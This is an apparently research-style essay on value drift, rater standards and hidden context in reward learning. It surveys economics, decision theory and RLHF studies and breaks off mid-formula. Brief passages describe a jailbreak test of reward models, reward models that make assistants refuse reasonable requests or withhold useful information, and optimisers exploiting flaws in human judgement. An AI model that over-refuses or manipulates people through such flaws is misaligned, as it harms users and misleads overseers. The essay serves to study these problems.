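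In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) had experts and ordinary users in nutrition and mathematics teaching write criteria in two stages, first after reading only the prompt and then after reading a model's output. Five language models did the same. The criteria changed between the stages, which confirms the drift. They also became more alike in the second stage, because everyone wrote criteria about features visible in the output. Experts added criteria in response to errors and ordinary users in response to gaps, while the language models did neither.

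Much of the drift, then, looks like a response to the particular outputs, since different outputs would have had different errors and prompted different additions. Some additions probably put into words a standard the person already had, as with the allergy. Others may give weight to a feature only because it appeared in the output. Researchers could separate the two kinds by showing two groups different outputs, then having both groups grade the same third set. If the groups graded it alike, the earlier outputs would have changed what people wrote down but not how they judged.

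### Annotators before and after a long task

People's judgments can also change as they gain experience with a task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people labelled dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, using labels for 20 techniques such as flattery. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

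On average, people kept only 65% of their original technique labels, although the total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816. Agreement between a person's first and second labels was 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is low, but higher than the agreement between different people, which was 0.32 in the first round and 0.33 in the last.

Some of the changes went consistently in one direction, which random inconsistency would not produce. People used the label "liking" 25% less often and "labelling" 46% more often, and the most common substitution was replacing "liking" with "labelling". Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that annotators were replacing broad, intuitive labels with more specific ones. The ten experts, who were psychologists and communication specialists, also listed more possible consequences of giving in to the influence, an average of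 3.3 per dialogue, up from 2.3. The number hardly changed among the adolescents, parents and teachers.

Learning about the task explains these changes well. Annotators became faster and more confident, and had more practice with the definitions. But in interviews they also described looking again at statements they had considered neutral and finding hidden intent. Without correct labels to compare with, there is no way to tell whether they had become better at detecting manipulation or had lowered their threshold for calling something manipulative.

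Markiewicz and colleagues also tested label quality by giving a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples and measuring how well its labels for the main set matched the annotators'. The score was 0.536 with examples from the last round and 0.521 with examples from the first. However, the same annotators had labelled the main set after the first round and a question-and-answer session about the task. The later examples may match it better because both were labelled after that session, even if the later labels are no more accurate. No group relabelled the 30 dialogues without doing the work in between, so the 35% of labels that people dropped reflects ordinary inconsistency as well as any effect of annotating.

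Falling agreement between raters is even weaker evidence of a changed standard. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last. Two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests inattention. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three had labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. These long gaps were more common in the later batches, which the students labelled over weeks of tests and deadlines. Tiredness and scheduling could account for much of the decline even if the students' standards stayed the same.

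### What happens when the model improves

When developers collect feedback in rounds, raters see fewer bad responses each round if training works, much as the students saw fewer unethical proposals. The raters' standard may then become stricter even if the assistant doesn't try to influence them.

Suppose that 30% of an assistant's responses are clearly harmful, 30% are borderline and 40% are harmless. Raters reject all the harmful ones, a third of the borderline ones and none of the rest, or 40% in total. Training then reduces the harmful share to 4% and leaves the borderline share as it was. If the raters' standard stayed the same, they would now reject 14% of responses. If they came to reject half of the borderline ones, as the younger adults did with the example proposal, they would reject 19%. In that case, the developers would underestimate their progress. A reward model trained on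 the new verdicts would also score borderline responses lower, and could make the assistant refuse reasonable requests.

The usual check on raters, measuring their agreement with each other, would not detect this shift in their standards. If all of them see the same improving responses, their standards can move together, and their agreement will stay high.

Choices between two responses should be less vulnerable to a shifting standard than yes-or-no verdicts. In a Bradley-Terry model, the choice depends on the gap between the two responses' scores, and a stricter standard that lowers both scores equally leaves that gap unchanged. This protection is probably incomplete, because a new criterion can favour one response over the other. Contrast with other cases may also change the gap. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, an uneven mix of colours changed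 how similar the colours looked to people, even when nobody asked them to sort the colours into categories.

Telling raters to be consistent probably won't be enough, since it helped little with the dots. If contrast with recent cases is the cause, developers could keep the mix steady by adding old, bad responses to each new batch. They could also test for contrast by placing the same anchor items in two batches, one of current responses and one that recreates the original mix. If raters judge an anchor more harshly than before only among current responses, that suggests contrast. If they judge it more harshly in both batches, the change persists even when the original mix is restored, and either the raters have learned something about the task or their standard has moved.

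## Are changed values and changed circumstances two things or two descriptions?

The students may have called more dots blue because each dot contrasted with earlier ones. If so, whether their judgement function changed depends on what counts as the case, x. The function changed if x is the dot alone, but not if x also includes the dots they had recently seen. Every example of concept shift raises the same issue, because the definitions of covariate shift and concept shift both refer to x.

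Suppose raters judge an assistant's reply telling someone with a persistent cough to see a doctor. The reply is approved by 90% of raters who can get an appointment within days, but only 40% of those who would have to wait for months.

| | First year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a short wait | 90% | 20% |
| Approval, short wait | 90% | 90% |
| Approval, long wait | 40% | 40% |
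| Overall approval | 85% | 50% |

If developers record only the question and the reply, approval of the same case has fallen from 85% to 50%, which is concept shift. If they also record the waiting time, c, approval of each kind of case is the same as before and only the mix has changed, which is covariate shift. In general,

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, c) P(c|x)

where the sum runs over all values of c. P(y|x) can therefore change because c has become more or less common, even if P(y|x, c) is fixed.

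This redescription is always possible. If approval had also fallen among people with short waits, one could add another variable to the record, then another, and eventually the date and the rater's name. P(y|x, c) would then be trivially fixed, since one person on one date has only one judgement function. But the old data contain no future dates, so the redescription only replaces a changed judgement function with a fixed one for which old and new cases don't overlap, and the new verdicts are as hard to predict as before.

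### Tastes as fixed as the Rocky Mountains

The boldest use of this move comes from economics, where Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) proposes treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explaining any difference in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. The Latin title, "there is no disputing about tastes", usually means that arguing about tastes is pointless because people differ. Stigler and Becker prefer to read it as meaning that people don't argue about tastes for the same reason they don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

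Their main example is a person who enjoys good music more the more they hear of it. The economist Alfred Marshall had treated this as a change in the person's tastes. Stigler and Becker explain it without one:

1. People do not want concerts or recordings for their own sake. They want music appreciation, M, and other things, Z, and the function U(M, Z) that measures their satisfaction never changes.
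2. They produce appreciation themselves, from time and from "consumption capital", S, which is their skill and experience as listeners. An hour of listening produces more appreciation when S is larger.
3. Listening adds to S, and so does education.
4. Each unit of appreciation therefore costs an experienced listener less time. Stigler and Becker call this cost a shadow price, because nobody sells appreciation in a shop.
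5. As the shadow price falls, people consume more appreciation relative to other things, just as they would buy more of anything else that became cheaper.

The shadow price is w/MP − A, where w is the person's hourly wage, MP is the extra appreciation from one more hour of listening, and A is the value of the future time that listening today will save.

To illustrate the model, suppose that an hour of listening produces S units of appreciation, the wage is $20, and A is small enough to ignore. A unit then costs $20 for a beginner with S = 1 and $5 for an experienced listener with S = 4. Listening time depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which consumption rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, appreciation grows in proportion to S^ε and hours of listening in proportion to S^(ε−1). With ε = 2, the experienced listener enjoys 16 times as much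 appreciation as the beginner and listens for four times as many hours. With ε = 0.5, the experienced listener enjoys twice as much appreciation but listens for half as many hours.

Using heroin, by contrast, reduces the capital for producing what Stigler and Becker call euphoria. If S falls to a quarter of its earlier level and ε is 0.5, euphoria halves while heroin use doubles. On this account, addicts want what they always wanted, but need more heroin to produce the same amount of euphoria.

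The model also predicts that a tax will reduce addicts' use of a harmful drug only slightly but will have a large effect on a beneficial habit such as music. Young people should adapt more than old people to a permanent change in their surroundings, even if both have the same tastes, because the old have skills suited to the earlier conditions and fewer years to benefit from new skills. This is a rival explanation for some of the generational differences that surveys record as differences in values.

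Someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and prefers vanilla now would ordinarily say that their tastes had changed. An article in Mises Daily objects that Stigler and Becker define such changes out of existence by treating each one as a change in consumption capital, while the constant tastes remain invisible. Stigler and Becker acknowledge that they have "partly translated" unstable tastes into variables of production, and they call their hypothesis trivial in the sense that it merely tells economists to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible. They would also welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. The lack of one is a large gap in a theory that gives everyone the same tastes.

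### One change of mind, three explanations

*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) examines how much behaviour fixed tastes can explain. Its three models differ in what they allow to change. In classical conditioning, people's preferences change only because they receive new information. Jeffrey conditioning also lets their prior beliefs change, but their fundamental desires stay the same. Generalised conditioning lets those desires change too.

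Suppose a vegetarian dish is worth 6 points to a diner, and a steak is worth 10 points, minus the chance that the animal suffered multiplied by how much the diner minds.

| What happens | Chance of suffering | How much the diner minds | Value of the steak | Simplest model that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 10 | 8 | |
| Learns that the restaurant buys from a factory farm | 90% | 10 | 1 | Classical |
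| Comes to think that cattle suffer more often, without any news | 50% | 10 | 5 | Jeffrey |
| Comes to care more about suffering | 20% | 30 | 4 | Generalised |

Each of the last three diners now orders the vegetarian dish, so we cannot tell from their orders alone whose values have changed. If the restaurant finds a supplier that brings the risk back to 20%, the diner who learned about the factory farm will return to steak, but the diner who cares more about suffering will not. An assistant built to assume that only information changes would recommend steak to both.

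One could still defend the claim that tastes are fixed by supposing that the last diner has another belief that nobody has noticed. Bradley answers that such suppositions may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they are meant to replace. This seems right, and the same objection applies to consumption capital if nobody can measure it.

### Fixed weights and shifting attention

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, take a middle position. People's preferences over options can change, but a deeper ranking stays fixed. In any situation, only some properties of the options motivate a person. The set of these properties, M, is the person's motivational state. A fixed "weighing relation" ranks combinations of properties, and preferences follow from the two together:

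x is at least as good as y in state M if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y)

Here M(x) is the set of properties in M that option x has, and ≥ is the weighing relation. Because ≥ ranks whole combinations of properties, the importance of one property may depend on which others are present, as Kagan argued for moral factors.

In their example, a person chooses between cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. The weighing relation ranks having both properties first, then health alone, then sweetness alone, then neither.

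| What motivates the person | Resulting preferences |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet and healthy, then only healthy, then only sweet, then neither |
| Sweetness alone | The two sweet cakes tie, ahead of the other two |
| Health alone | The two healthy cakes tie, ahead of the other two |
| Neither | All four tie |

A person is offered two cakes, one sweet but unhealthy and the other healthy but not sweet. They take the healthy cake if both sweetness and health matter to them at that moment, and the sweet one if only sweetness does. Their choice can change without their learning or forgetting anything about either cake.

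The main advantage of explaining preference changes by salience rather than by new information is that it covers cases where the person learns nothing. Dietrich and List describe someone fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because they predict that, inside, the tempting properties of wine would become salient and reverse their preference against drinking it. Walking into the bar would teach this person nothing new about wine. Learning also tends to go in one direction, because it rules out possibilities permanently, whereas people may switch back and forth between two preferences as their surroundings change.

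With this model, a developer could need far fewer observations. Choices made when both sweetness and health matter reveal the whole weighing relation, which then predicts the other three rows of the table. But the developer also has to know which properties will motivate the person in a new situation. Without any assumption about that, the theory could explain almost any choice. Dietrich and List show that modest assumptions make it testable. For instance, if at most three properties can motivate someone at once, they can sort the options into at most 2³ = 8 levels.

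Some people in the kidney studies relied on fewer features from one session to the next. On this account, their weighing of the features could have stayed constant while they attended to fewer of them. But the theory can't explain someone who starts to rank sweetness above health while both still matter to them. Their weighing relation itself would have changed, which is the best candidate in this framework for a change in values.

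Dietrich and List also offer a second reading of their own model. The weighing relation can count as a stable preference over options as the person perceives them. The cake eater's preferences then never change, only how the cakes appear. They consider the choice between the two readings partly a matter of taste, and suggest that psychology may have to settle it. The mathematics is the same either way. (Schwarz, a philosopher, notes that applied decision theory already has a similar model, in which the things people prefer are combinations of attributes.)

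### Context that nobody recorded

Machine learning researchers met the same problem in systems that learn from a stream of examples. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, attribute concept drift to changes in something the learner cannot see. "Mild weather" means something different in Siberia than in Central Africa, and Beatles fans had a different idea of a fashionable haircut from Depeche Mode fans. Stigler and Becker would reply that both groups of fans wanted social distinction and only the haircut that provided it had changed.

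Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the idea to RLHF, where the hidden context may be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, the month, or the rater's random error. A reward model that gives each response a single score has to combine judgements from all these contexts. Siththaranjan et al. prove that standard training does so by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by the average probability that people prefer each one to another option. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any option any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

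Suppose 60% of people have a short wait for a doctor and 40% have a long one, and an assistant can give one of three replies about a cough.

| Reply | Rank, short wait | Rank, long wait | Average share preferring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a doctor now | 1st | 3rd | (60% + 60%) / 2 = 60% |
| Try home care, then see a doctor | 2nd | 1st | (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70% |
| Home care only | 3rd | 2nd | (40% + 0%) / 2 = 20% |

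Most people prefer seeing a doctor now to either alternative, yet the reward model gives its highest score to trying home care first. Without the reply that recommends only home care, seeing a doctor now would have won by 60% to 40%. The ranking also depends on the hidden share of people with short waits. If that share rises to 70%, seeing a doctor now scores 70% and trying home care first scores 65%, so the order reverses although nobody in either group has changed their mind.

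The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the original example, people with short waits could pretend to rank "try home care first" last and "home care" just above it. The average for "try home care first" would fall from 70% to 40%, and their favourite reply would win.

Comparisons also leave out how much each option matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Training on the applicants' choices teaches the assistant to mention the grant less often. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose information they may need to afford college. No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because different strengths of preference can produce the same choices. But if hidden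 context adds the same kind of independent random variation to the value of every option, the learned ranking will normally match the ranking by average benefit.

Developers may be able to detect hidden context without knowing what it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of one. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the text of the responses explains. It was 0.89 on comparisons raters had made for helpfulness and 0.77 on those made for harmlessness. When the researchers mixed the two sets without recording each rater's aim, r² fell to 0.53.

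The range of scores was useful in a test with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. A model that judged each response by the low end of its range did so for 13%, while its accuracy on helpfulness was only 2 percentage points lower. However, a low r² does not show what is missing from the record, or even that anything worth recording is missing, because random error also counts as hidden context.

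### When a longer description is worth having

Adding c to the record is useful when developers can observe c and its values recur. Both conditions hold for waiting times. A developer who knows how people with long and short waits judge the replies can predict overall approval for any new mix of the two, and an assistant that knows a user's waiting time can choose the right reply.

Recurrence can help even when c stays hidden. The programs that Widmer and Kubat built learn mainly from a window of recent examples. A sharp drop in accuracy suggests that the context has changed, so the program discards more of the old examples. One version also stores its earlier rules and tries them again after a suspected change, so it need not relearn winter weather every year. *Tracking Context Changes Through Meta-Learning* (Widmer, 1997) describes programs that learn to recognise the context while they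 work, and reports substantial gains in accuracy where contexts change. Widmer and Kubat acknowledge that no program can keep up if the correct answer switches at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every example.

Whether c is useful or empty can depend on something as small as how the date is recorded. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention that raters' preferences may depend on the day of the week or the month. Because these recur, verdicts from past Mondays may help predict verdicts on future ones. The full date never recurs, so saying that people judged differently in 2026 because it was 2026 only restates that their judgements changed.

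If researchers infer a person's consumption capital only from the fact that the person now listens to more music, it doesn't explain the increase. If they measure it by past hours of listening or years of training, they can check whether two people with the same history and the same wage spend similar amounts of time on music. The theory is then informative because it could fail that test.

Developers can apply this to ratings with anchor items. Suppose approval of "see a doctor" has fallen and developers suspect waiting times. They can show new raters two versions of the old case, one with an appointment available within days and the other with a six-month wait. If approval is still 90% for the short wait and 40% for the long one, the change in circumstances explains the fall. If only 60% approve when the wait is short, people's standards have changed or another unrecorded circumstance is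 affecting their ratings. Developers could look for such circumstances indefinitely. Once they find none that they can observe and expect to see again, it is more useful to call the remaining change a change in values, because they will need new verdicts to learn it.

Even a complete record of c would leave open whose evaluation should count. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let people's evaluations depend on their cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. They point out that adding this state to the description of the situation does not resolve the question. A single fixed function might correctly predict that someone will refuse heroin before trying it and demand it once addicted. An assistant that knew this function would still have to decide which of the two evaluations to follow.

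## Is there already a human judgement about situations nobody has faced?

We can tell whether people have changed how they judge a case by comparing their present verdict with their earlier one, but a new kind of case has no earlier verdict. In the example of blunt criticism, people now welcome it for 10% of children's stories, but the old data contain no children's stories.

Chen and Xia prove that such a gap makes concept shift ill-defined. The support of a setting is the set of cases that can occur in it, and the old data determine P(y|x) only within the old support. For each kind of case, the approval rate multiplied by the share of such cases must equal the share of all data that consists of approved cases of that kind. For children's stories in the old setting, this condition is

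c × 0 = 0

where c is the old approval rate for stories. Any c from 0% to 100% satisfies it. In the new setting, 40% of texts are casual, 40% are professional and 20% are stories. Approval of blunt criticism has risen from 30% to 45% for casual texts and stayed at 80% for professional ones. The average change in verdicts over the new mix is therefore 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × |10 − c| percentage points. It is 6 points if c is 10% and 24 points if c is 100%, and the old data fit both equally well.

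### Comparing new cases with similar old ones

Chen and Xia's repair is to compare verdicts on similar cases when the same case does not occur in both settings:

1. Choose a measure of distance between cases.
2. Find the cheapest way to turn the old mix of cases into the new one, where moving some of the cases costs their share times the distance. Mathematicians call this optimal transport. A small extra term in the cost ensures that there is exactly one best plan.
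3. For each pair of cases in the plan, measure the gap between the old verdicts on the old case and the new verdicts on the new one, then average the gaps.

For approval rates, the result is

shift = Σ γ(x, x′) |p(x) − p′(x′)|

where γ is the share of the plan that pairs old case x with new case x′, and p and p′ are the old and new approval rates. In the example, the plan pairs 40% of the texts as casual with casual and 20% as professional with professional. The remaining casual texts pair half with professional texts and half with stories. If the extra term is negligible, the shift is 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 20 points.

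This gives a definite answer, but half of that answer comes from comparing casual texts with professional ones, although nobody has changed their mind about professional texts. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know whether people's values have changed, but it matters less for Chen and Xia's main purpose, which is to limit how large a model's error can be in the new setting.

The estimate also requires verdicts from both settings, and it compares individual verdicts instead of approval rates. If half of all people approve of a case in both settings, two randomly chosen verdicts differ half the time, so the estimate is 50 points even though the true shift is zero. Chen and Xia show that this overestimate is small when the case almost determines the verdict, but controversial cases don't meet that condition.

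Someone also has to decide which cases are similar. A children's story might resemble a hobby blog because an amateur wrote it, or a grant application because its author hopes to impress a publisher. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) is an interview about the related problem of extending a concept sensibly to unfamiliar situations. Physicists had to extend "mass" when they learned about special relativity, and an image classifier has to extend "hot dog" when it sees a new combination of sausage and bread. Armstrong also discusses whether there is only one right extension.

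### A robot that meets lava

A system can at least recognise that its instructions do not cover a new case. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Alice expects only grass and dirt, and the reward works well there, but then the robot encounters lava, which she never considered.

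Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward that Alice wrote as evidence about the reward she intended. They assume that she probably wrote something that leads to good behaviour, by her own intended standard, in the environment she had in mind:

P(written reward | intended reward w) ∝ exp(β w·φ)

Here w lists the value of each type of terrain, φ is the average amount of each type that the robot crosses in training when it follows the written reward, and β reflects how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention:

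P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

The term Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) over all the rewards the designer might have written. Since the training environment has no lava, the lava entry in φ is 0 whatever she writes. The value of lava therefore drops out of the formula, and if the robot's prior treated that value as independent of the others, its probability distribution over it stays the same.

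Suppose reaching the target is worth 20 points and each step on dirt subtracts 1. The robot can cross two squares of dirt and three of lava, or take a detour over nine squares of dirt. Three intentions fit the training evidence equally well.

| Route | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 18 | −12 | 48 | 18 | −12 |
| Around it | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

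A robot that takes Alice's reward literally, with lava worth 0, drives through the lava. A robot that considers all three possibilities and maximises the average does the same, because averaging ignores how uncertain the values are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

Worst cases are meaningful only relative to a reference point. Subtracting 40 points from both routes in the "+10" column would not change which route scores higher under that reward. But the detour's worst case would then be −29, and the cautious robot would drive into the lava. The best reference point the researchers tried was the robot's average behaviour in training.

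In simulations, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava when its sensors identified each terrain directly. When two sensors that had always matched in training gave conflicting readings on a new kind of square, the robot went to a target that both recognised. It still avoided lava when it had only raw measurements and no lava sensor. The task became much harder when Alice trained a classifier to label every square as grass, dirt or target, and attached her reward to the labels. The classifier had to give lava one of those three labels, and sometimes labelled it "target". A reward model that describes every response in terms of familiar features could hide unfamiliar cases in the same way.

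A cautious robot would also avoid a new terrain that Alice would love. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask her. This would work for lava, since Alice surely has a view on it even though she left it out. Asking may be less helpful when she has no view yet.

### Values that people discover

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), retells a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as they look, another calls them as they are, and the last says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Similarly, people's values might exist before anyone asks about them, or people might form them when they answer.

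The post *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a project that needs values to exist in advance. A system would learn a utility function that assigns a number to every possible outcome and covers everything people care about. In the comments, the post's author argues that such a function exists as long as one can rank all possible courses of action, since one can then construct a function that makes the top one best. This is correct but settles little, because people who doubt that unfamiliar situations already have an answer also doubt that a complete ranking exists.

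Economists have better evidence. The "discovered preference hypothesis", from Plott's *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), holds that people choose inconsistently in unfamiliar tasks but find stable preferences with practice. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, call the evidence mixed, though in several experiments people's choices became more rational with experience. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig tested the idea in an online experiment in *Preference Discovery* (2019). People learned their preferences, but there was more error than the researchers' theory predicted. They add that people may never discover some of their preferences, because trying new things is costly.

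The main objection is that convergence doesn't show that the preference was there at the start. In some of the experiments that Delaney and colleagues cite, people converge on an "induced value", which the experimenter sets by assigning each item a monetary value, so there is a right answer to discover. In other tasks, practice could create a stable preference as easily as reveal one, and nobody has had any practice with situations that have never occurred.

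### Values that the question creates

Psychologists have found that people's preferences can depend on how one asks for them. In a study that Lichtenstein and Slovic ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered pairs of bets such as these:

| Bet | Chance to win | Chance to lose | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11/12: 12 chips | 1/12: 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Riskier | 2/12: 79 chips | 10/12: 5 chips | 9 chips |

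People first chose between a safer bet and a riskier one, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two about equally often, but priced the riskier bet higher 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one, reversing their preference. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the odds, while people choosing pay more attention to the odds. As this predicts, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes instead of money.

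The effect extends to moral questions. In one study, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that saved fewer at a lower cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally good. Only 4% of the choices inferred from their figures favoured saving more lives. In another study, many people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer.

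In 1979, long before proposing that people discover their preferences, Plott and a fellow economist, Grether, ran experiments designed to discredit the psychologists' results as applied to economics, but the preference reversals persisted. Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences on the spot, at least for complex or unfamiliar options. In a later book, *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic add that people may use whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. If so, raters could favour one of two new kinds of response when choosing between them, but favour the other when giving numerical scores. A reward model would learn whichever ranking the developers' method produced.

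This evidence also has limits. Economists eventually made the reversals disappear in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. In a study that Slovic describes, only 10% of reversals involved inconsistent choices. The rest came from a mismatch between choices and prices, so people were fairly consistent within one method. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision but were back where they started a week later, and in another experiment within 15 minutes. Simon and colleagues take this to show that people construct preferences for the decision at hand, but it also suggests that people had an earlier preference to return to.

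Both accounts are probably right about some cases. People in the kidney studies picked the same patient at least 99% of the time when the choice was easy, which would be surprising if the question had created their preference. For a new kind of case, developers could ask people for choices, scores and prices, and vary the wording. If the answers agree, developers can reasonably treat them as a judgement people already had. If they disagree, the method developers choose will partly determine the answer they get.

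### Experiences that change the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, and also change what they care about. Becoming a parent may do both. Paul also imagines a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have become vampires all recommend it, but the change altered the standards by which they judge their new lives. Someone who is still human does not know what such a life is like. On this view, neither has a judgement that settles the matter for the other.

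The obvious objection is that prospective parents can ask people like them how they felt about having children, even if they cannot imagine it themselves. Paul replies that such reports leave out what the experience would be like for the person choosing. The objection is sensible for parenthood but much weaker when nobody has had the experience. Still, few experiences seem to be transformative. In the panel surveys, lasting change within people accounted for only 3–8% of the variation in their answers. But those surveys covered ordinary lives, so they cannot show how people would respond to something unprecedented.

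Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, made a similar point in the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*. The post assumes researchers have unlimited data, even from people placed in simulated worlds with false memories. Dai objected that people with different life experiences would be different people with different values, so no single consistent utility function would describe their choices. The author suggested starting from the person as they are now, with all their real memories, and adding only new experiences. But the person's later values may still depend on which persuasive arguments they hear first.

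Dai then proposed learning in two stages. The system would first ask how people want to live while they work out their values, perhaps in a safe place with time to think and talk. It would then learn their values only from people living that way. This assumes that people are right about how they want to work out their values. The author doubted that, and Dai agreed it was probably false. Still, it seems a more modest assumption than assuming people are right about everything.

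### When human judgement itself fails

Even if people do have a judgement about a strange situation, it may be a poor guide. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* quotes a comparison of a human being to "a really badly designed AI" that has passed tests on only a narrow range of inputs. Dai's argument develops the same comparison:

1. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data.
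2. Human values also developed in a limited range of situations, and there is no clear reason to expect them to be more robust.
3. Outside that range, people's evaluations may therefore be close to random.
4. A system that copies them faithfully will copy the random part too.

Human judgement normally remains the standard for a reward model under covariate shift, but here it stops being a useful standard. An optimising system makes this worse because, when it searches for whatever people approve of most, it may find what Dai compares to adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit a flaw in a model. Dai's examples include more powerful forms of addiction to video games and social media, and moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. People might also gain power faster than they develop morally. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of Dai's argument concludes that AI systems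 should act more cautiously than people and avoid human biases.

In the forum discussion, one commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong when values are the standard, and argued that someone with no view about two alien situations would be indifferent between them rather than have random preferences. Dai answered that people evaluate their mental picture of a situation, so they can't evaluate one that is too strange to picture. Dai also thought that some values are more arbitrary than others, and that a value someone acquired because a cosmic ray hit their brain deserves less weight than one they can justify after long reflection. This is a good reason to give some verdicts more weight than others, but it requires an account of which reflection to trust.

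Another commenter thought the comparison with machines was weaker than it looks. People's quick reactions may well be "horribly wrong" in new environments, but people can also reason explicitly and notice when a case is strange. Such reasoning has worked far outside the conditions humans evolved in, whereas adversarial examples fool image classifiers with inputs very close to their training data. Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction. Cults and conspiracy theories show that people can already exploit this, and a powerful optimiser might do so much more effectively.

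A third reply was that if people could recognise that their values had failed, an accurate model of them would recognise it too, and if they never could, nobody could solve the problem. This argument is incomplete, because people may recognise a mistake only years later or after talking it over with friends. A model of their immediate verdicts would contain the mistake but not the later correction. Other participants agreed that people judge some situations badly, but disagreed about how urgent the problem is and whether machine learning methods would help.

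A related argument on the same forums is that a rapid, permanent change of environment is enough to cause value drift, even if nobody alters people's minds or manipulates them. When change is slow, people can consider each new situation while most of their lives are still familiar, and decide whether they endorse the values it encourages. When change is fast, they have to extend their values to strange situations without that check. AI could create this risk for people even if it did exactly what they asked, and AI systems would face the same risk until they could anticipate it. Asking people about a new technology before it arrives would preserve some of the check, but if Paul is right, they may not yet be able to understand what they are judging.

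## If people's values change, which version should a system follow?

The simplest policy is to follow people's most recent judgements. If developers give old and new comparisons equal weight, their assistant learns an average over several years, which may not match what anyone thinks now. *Right Now, Wrong Then* proposes a remedy. It starts from a Bradley-Terry formula in which the scores depend on time:

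P(a preferred to b at time t) = sigmoid(r(a, t) − r(b, t))

Developers want the scores for the present time, T, but almost all of their comparisons are older. Non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO) trains the assistant on these comparisons as ordinary DPO does, except that it multiplies the loss for each comparison by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the newest comparisons count in full, those made 14 steps earlier count about half as much, and those made 50 steps earlier count 8% as much. As γ approaches 1, the method turns back into ordinary DPO.

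### What discounting gains and loses

Suppose developers collect the same number of verdicts on casual texts in each of 100 weeks, and approval of blunt criticism jumps from 30% to 67.5% after week 80. Equal weighting gives an estimate of 37.5%, so the assistant keeps withholding criticism that most people now welcome. With γ = 0.95, the last 20 weeks carry 65% of the weight and the estimate is 54%, which is still too low but high enough for the assistant to start offering blunt criticism.

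Now suppose a user's values don't change. Each week the user compares a gentle response with a blunt one, with a fixed 60% chance of preferring the gentle one. After 100 weeks, equal weighting has about a 2% chance of wrongly picking the blunt response as the user's favourite. Discounting older verdicts raises this to about 10%, because the 100 weighted verdicts carry only as much information as 39 unweighted ones. Many people in the kidney studies reversed difficult choices without any clear change of mind, and for them discounting would mostly discard useful evidence.

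The theory behind NS-DPO reflects this cost. For a simplified class of language models, *Right Now, Wrong Then* proves a limit on how far the trained assistant can fall short of the best one for present preferences. The limit shrinks with n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Methods that assume fixed preferences achieve n^(−1/2). Halving the limit therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. The proof sets γ to

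γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

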